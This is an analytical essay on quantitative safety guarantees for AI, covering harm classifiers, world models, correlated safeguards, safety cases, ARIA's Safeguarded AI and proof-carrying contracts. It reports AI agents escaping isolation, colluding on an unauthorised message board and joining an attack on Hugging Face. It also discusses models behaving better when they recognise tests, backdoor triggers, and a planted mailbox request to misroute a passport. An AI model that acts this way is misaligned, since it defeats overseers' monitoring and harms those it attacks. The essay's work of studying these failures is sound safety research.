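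A measurable substitute for harm, such as the score of a learned harm classifier, may track harm well in ordinary cases and still diverge from it when a system searches for outputs that score well. Suppose the classifier wrongly passes one harmful answer in 1,000. That rate might be tolerable for a system that proposes only one answer. But if the classifier's errors are independent, a system that tries 3,000 harmful variants has about a 95% chance of finding one that passes. The classifier's failure probability therefore depends on how hard the system searches, and an average over ordinary answers does not measure that.

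Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies:

- Engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole system, as the VERIFAI toolkit does for a car that must not hit anything.
- They can choose conditions that suffice for safety without being necessary, for example that the system has no incentive to influence anything outside its task.
- They can start with narrow rules. A machine that makes DNA could provably refuse to make certain pathogens, and a computer could provably reject every login without the right credentials.
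- Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not peculiar to this one.

The narrow rules are convincing because a list of forbidden DNA sequences has a definite meaning, although somebody still has to decide which sequences belong on it. The last reply seems weaker. Developers who train a model on imperfect feedback have the same problem, but they don't need to claim a numerical bound on all harm, which is the claim that requires a small $g$.

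Someone also has to choose the acceptable level of risk. The British government's research agency ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that pursues guarantees of this kind. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, describes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. It lists as an open problem how the people affected could deliberate over such limits. Ammann also expects that as AI systems take over proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must therefore audit carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will also help to write and criticise specifications. A proof checker cannot detect whether such help was honest, because a proof can be valid even when the specification is bad.

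### World models and test distributions

Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft controller by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to produce much of the model for a system that talks to people or trades in markets. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide, from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models with a proof that they faithfully simplify the laws of physics. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that must come from observation.

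One approach, which Yoshua Bengio has developed, keeps many theories of the world instead of one. A neural network learns to estimate the probability $P(T \mid D)$ of each theory $T$ given the data $D$. The probability that an action does harm is then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid D) = \sum_T P(\text{harm} \mid T)\,P(T \mid D).$$

Suppose a theory with probability 0.99 gives an action one chance in a million of doing harm, and a theory with probability 0.01 gives it one chance in ten. Weighted by these probabilities, the total risk of harm is about 0.001, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely theory. The method's main attraction is that it includes this risk, which a verifier using only the most probable theory would underestimate by a factor of about a thousand. Its weakness is that the result depends on small weights such as the 0.01, which the data may hardly constrain. If the network estimates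 that weight as 0.001 instead, the calculated risk falls about tenfold. The method also cannot give any weight to a theory it cannot represent.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model at all. By their formula, if a policy provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. This is the same formula as for components that fail independently, and the guarantee weakens just as fast with more steps. For an assistant that works for a year in steps of one minute, a guarantee of 0.99 needs a model that is wrong at most about twice in 100 million steps.

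Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently good models must be possible. This may well be true, but it does not show that people could audit such a model or that a verifier could compute with it. A guarantee also requires more of its model, which must be right about every plan the system might follow, whereas an attacker's model only has to be right about one plan that works.

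They also point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. That is a good reason to build one, but it does not make the resulting number small.

A model can avoid precise predictions by allowing a set of possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, as model checkers treat a scheduler, so that the specification must hold whatever people do. This works for a robot arm behind a fence. It is probably too strict for a chatbot, since almost any useful advice leads to harm under some conceivable reaction. Narrowing the set of reactions makes the chatbot usable, but the narrower set is an assumption that has to be justified.

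Developers who rely on tests instead of a world model face the same question about their test distribution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from that summer. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. They paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. OpenAI concluded that evaluations should reflect the distribution and length of real tasks, and reported that improving on the new ones led to safer behaviour in production. The new evaluations can represent only failures that had already happened, so $\varepsilon$ is smaller than before but still unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and recommend assuming that the distribution will shift, because using powerful AI systems creates new situations.

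### Bounds on each part

For catastrophic harm, the bound on each part has to be extremely small, and testing alone can't establish it, as is also true of aircraft software. Suppose an AI service answers 100 million requests a day. To guarantee with the union bound that the probability of a catastrophic answer in a year is below 1%, the failure probability per request must be at most $2.7\times10^{-13}$. Showing this at 95% confidence would take as many failure-free requests as the service receives in 300 years.

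Dalrymple and colleagues also understate how much testing is needed. They suggest that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without needing its test driver, it probably fails less than once per million miles. By the formula for runs without failures, those million miles give 63% confidence in that claim, and 95% confidence requires three million miles without a failure.

They therefore hope to rely on proofs. A proof is hard to find but easy to check with a few hundred lines of code, so an untrusted AI system can safely do the search. They propose training such a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world. An AI coding assistant generated the proofs for the simulated drone in ScenicProver in minutes, which suggests that producing proofs is starting to take less work.

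Even when proofs become easier to produce, they still need a specification, and a large neural network has none for its individual parts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the resulting task as compositional verification without compositional specifications. They cite techniques that infer both the components and the contracts between them from the whole system. Ammann doubts that a neural network controlling a power grid will always have a closed-form proof of stability. She favours learned certificates, a family that includes the barrier functions used for steering and brakes. An AI system trains the certificate, and a small trusted program checks it. This approach is plausible for controllers of physical systems, which have equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for a conversation.

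### Copies and layers that fail together

Developers rarely expect one safeguard to be enough, so they combine several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, including sandboxes that isolate a model from other computers, monitoring of its actions, and alignment, which means training it to act as people intend. If one layer fails, others help prevent or limit the harm.

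Suppose that per task the model attempts something harmful with probability 0.01, the monitor misses an attempt with probability 0.01, and the sandbox has an exploitable flaw with probability 0.001. If these events are independent, all three occur together in one task in ten million. Without that assumption, the upper bound on that probability is 0.001, which is ten thousand times higher. Independence is hard to believe here because the layers share a cause of failure, the model's ability. A model that is better at finding flaws in a sandbox is probably also better at hiding the search from a monitor.

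Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for redundant components, on the condition that the components are independent. One of their examples is an ensemble of models that detects malicious inputs. The correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 measured between two language models' answers, described above, suggest that such ensembles will seldom meet this condition.

Copies of one model are an extreme case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

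Suppose tests of single agents had shown that each joins such an attack with probability at most 1%. If the agents were independent, the expected number of attackers would be at most 12, and 700 would be practically impossible. Without independence, the expected number is still at most 12, but 700 agents could attack in 1.7% of runs and none in the rest. The 1% limit holds in both cases, so it cannot rule out the mass attack without the independence assumption.

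A limit on failure probability measured on isolated agents assumes isolation, so the contract guarantees nothing once the agents exchange messages. Their runs also stop being independent evidence. If 1,200 independent agents all behave well, this supports a failure probability of at most 0.0025 at 95% confidence. But if the agents read the same message board, their good behaviour is closer to a single observation.

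OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes and contact agents they should be isolated from. This seems the right response because it tests the assumption directly. But even if these models find no channel, a more capable successor might.

### Systems that recognise tests

Unlike a bridge, an AI system might behave differently when it is inspected, so a test campaign of any size could mislead. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for the case in which a system detects features that occur only in tests and behaves well when it sees them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, reported evidence of a related effect, in which models took fewer covert actions when they recognised that they were being tested.

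The effect on a bound depends on how well the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of real tasks as real but also mistakes 10% of tests for real tasks, and that it misbehaves only when it believes the task is real. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure probability in tests is at most 0.001. The model mistook about 300 of these tests for real tasks, so it misbehaves in at most 1% of the tasks it believes are real. The bound on real tasks is therefore $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, nine times the bound from the tests.

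This is the likelihood-ratio bound for distribution shift, with a ratio of 9. An additive bound would be useless in this example because the total-variation distance between tests and use is at least 0.8. If the model recognises every test, the ratio is infinite and clean tests give no evidence about its behaviour in use. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a malicious version in which someone plants a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. Because the trigger never occurs in the tests, no number of ordinary tests would help.

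Developers can respond by making tests harder to recognise, so that the ratio stays small. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which they block further progress. Recognition is easy to count when a model writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, but hard to measure when the model recognises the test without writing so. OpenAI also treats models that leave out an intention to cheat as harder to monitor than models that state it.

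A proof avoids the problem because it covers every input in the model, including those that look real to the system, so there is no test for the system to recognise. This is probably the best argument for guaranteed safe AI, and it applies just as strongly to proofs about small parts of a system.

### Numbers in frontier safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain their decisions about developing and deploying a system. The same year, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for its own models. Its researchers thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety was probably infeasible, but they wanted a clear, checkable argument that would ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

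Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote that nobody could yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI. They did not know, among other things, how to state the top-level claim, how far arguments and evaluations generalise, or how to quantify confidence in an argument.

A small chance that a safety argument is flawed can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose a safety case puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million, but reviewers see a 5% chance that the argument has a flaw, in which case the probability of catastrophe would be 1%. The overall probability is then about 0.0005, or 500 times the safety case's estimate. Refining the one-in-a-million estimate would barely change this total. Lowering the total would require evidence that the argument itself is correct, which a 99.9% sampling confidence level does not provide.

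OpenAI took up safety cases after the July attack. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The guidelines cover training, not deployment. By November the company reported that it had introduced safety cases.

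The reported requirements are mostly procedures. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the author of a safety case writes a dissent, looking for holes in the case and assessing the risk independently. Senior reviewers then examine the case, and any reviewer can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

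The pause plan works like a contract's assumption, since the permission to train lapses when a condition behind it fails. None of this needs a probability, and a veto may protect people better than a number that nobody believes. But without numbers, reviewers never write down the total risk. If they approve 20 runs and privately consider each at most 1% likely to end in disaster, they have accepted a total risk of up to 20%. Rough estimates, with the assumptions behind them, would at least let reviewers notice this.

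In November 2026 OpenAI also proposed industry-wide limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would show that their safeguards suffice before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company suggested comparing models on several evaluations, including perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to measure and indicates how capable a model is, but it gives no bound on how often a monitor misses something.

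### Safeguarded AI moves to software

The history of ARIA's programme offers some evidence of which uses of guarantees are practical. The programme began in 2024 with a plan to demonstrate AI systems that control physical processes under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks proposed actions against a world model and a specification.

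In November 2025 the programme cancelled a planned phase in which a dedicated team would have developed specialised AI systems. Its director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that phase to its tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the total budget as £59 million, including £22 million for eight projects on proving the security of real software and hardware. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

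The reasons concern events outside the mathematics. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA also concedes that fast progress falsified its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available. If people can use such a model directly, a guarantee on the gatekeeper does not cover that use. The five premises do not address this problem, since even a perfect bound applies only to systems that someone chooses to deploy under it.

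Cybersecurity is also where the premises are easiest to meet. A program's code is an almost complete model of the program, and "no outsider can read this memory" is a precise specification. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. The remaining assumptions are mostly about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

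### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) makes the same shift towards a small, precise boundary for AI agents that spend money or handle documents. An agent may propose anything, but each action must come with a formal proof that it keeps an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent runs inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the tools that the contract provides. The proposal does not try to bound the probability that an agent misbehaves.

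In one example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract requires at every moment that spending commitments not exceed €2,000, that the passport go only to the consulate, and that every booked hotel have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement to be proved is false and the Airlock rejects the request. Later, a message in the agent's mailbox asks it to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock rejects that request too, although it cannot detect either the conflict of interest or the trick.

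For a booking that can cost up to $m$ euros, the Airlock requires a proof that

$$\text{spent}(s) + m \le 2000$$

in every state $s$ that is consistent with the contract and with what the agent can see. If the agent has committed €900, it can prove this for a booking of €1,100 but not for one of €1,200. The real condition also covers changes that may happen while the request waits.

The guarantee then follows by induction, because the clauses hold when the contract starts and each action preserves them. Risk does not accumulate with the number of actions, whereas the total risk from a module that fails with a small probability at each step eventually exceeds any risk budget. The clauses correspond to a barrier certificate whose expected value never rises, and the agent corresponds to a scheduler in a probabilistic automaton that can make the worst possible choice every time. Ciliberto and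 colleagues prove their theorem for every agent, including a malicious one, so the guarantee holds whether or not the agent recognises tests.

Probability comes back through the assumptions:

| Assumption | In the travel example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | No false statement about the budget gets through | A bug in the checker |
| The models of the tools cover everything the tools can do | A booking never costs more than its stated maximum | A hotel adds a fee that the model omits |
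| The records stay true of the world (fidelity) | Every transfer of the passport appears in the log | A service forwards the document without reporting it |
| The clauses are enough for what the parties want (adequacy) | A hotel rated 7 suits the family | The rating ignores the building site next door |

If the theorem holds whenever all its assumptions do, the probability of harm is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails. This is the union bound again, applied to a handful of fixed claims instead of thousands of decisions by a neural network. Engineers can examine these claims once and reuse the result for every agent.

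Average failure rates are not enough for safety arguments about advanced AI. Suppose one hotel in 10,000 adds an unmodelled fee. For an ordinary customer, the risk per booking is 0.0001. An agent that earns a commission from that hotel may choose it every time, so the relevant figure is the failure rate at the worst hotel the agent can book.

The example also still depends on a learned component, an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates the hotels. Both parties accept this model as the judge, and its verdict counts as the truth under the contract. The agent cannot improve a bad rating by asking again, because the Airlock records the first answer. But a hotel owner who stages the photographs might obtain an 8, and the proof would still succeed. The family therefore needs to know how often the judge wrongly approves a bad hotel, such as one time in 100, based on tests with hotels whose owners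 try to deceive it.

Isolation is the most worrying assumption after July 2026. Ciliberto and colleagues show that their guarantees can fail if the agent has any other way to act on the world. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. The Airlock is also a sandbox, though its software is open and both parties can inspect it. Its isolation deserves far more scrutiny than the proofs, which a computer already checks.

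Proof-carrying contracts suit payments, bookings and access to files, where a clause can define exactly what must not happen. They are less useful for an agent that gives advice, since a clause against manipulative messages would need a definition of manipulation. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the construction for a single agent under a single contract. If a family gives two agents €2,000 each to spend from an account that holds €3,000, both agents can satisfy their contracts while the account runs out of money, unless a clause limits their total spending.
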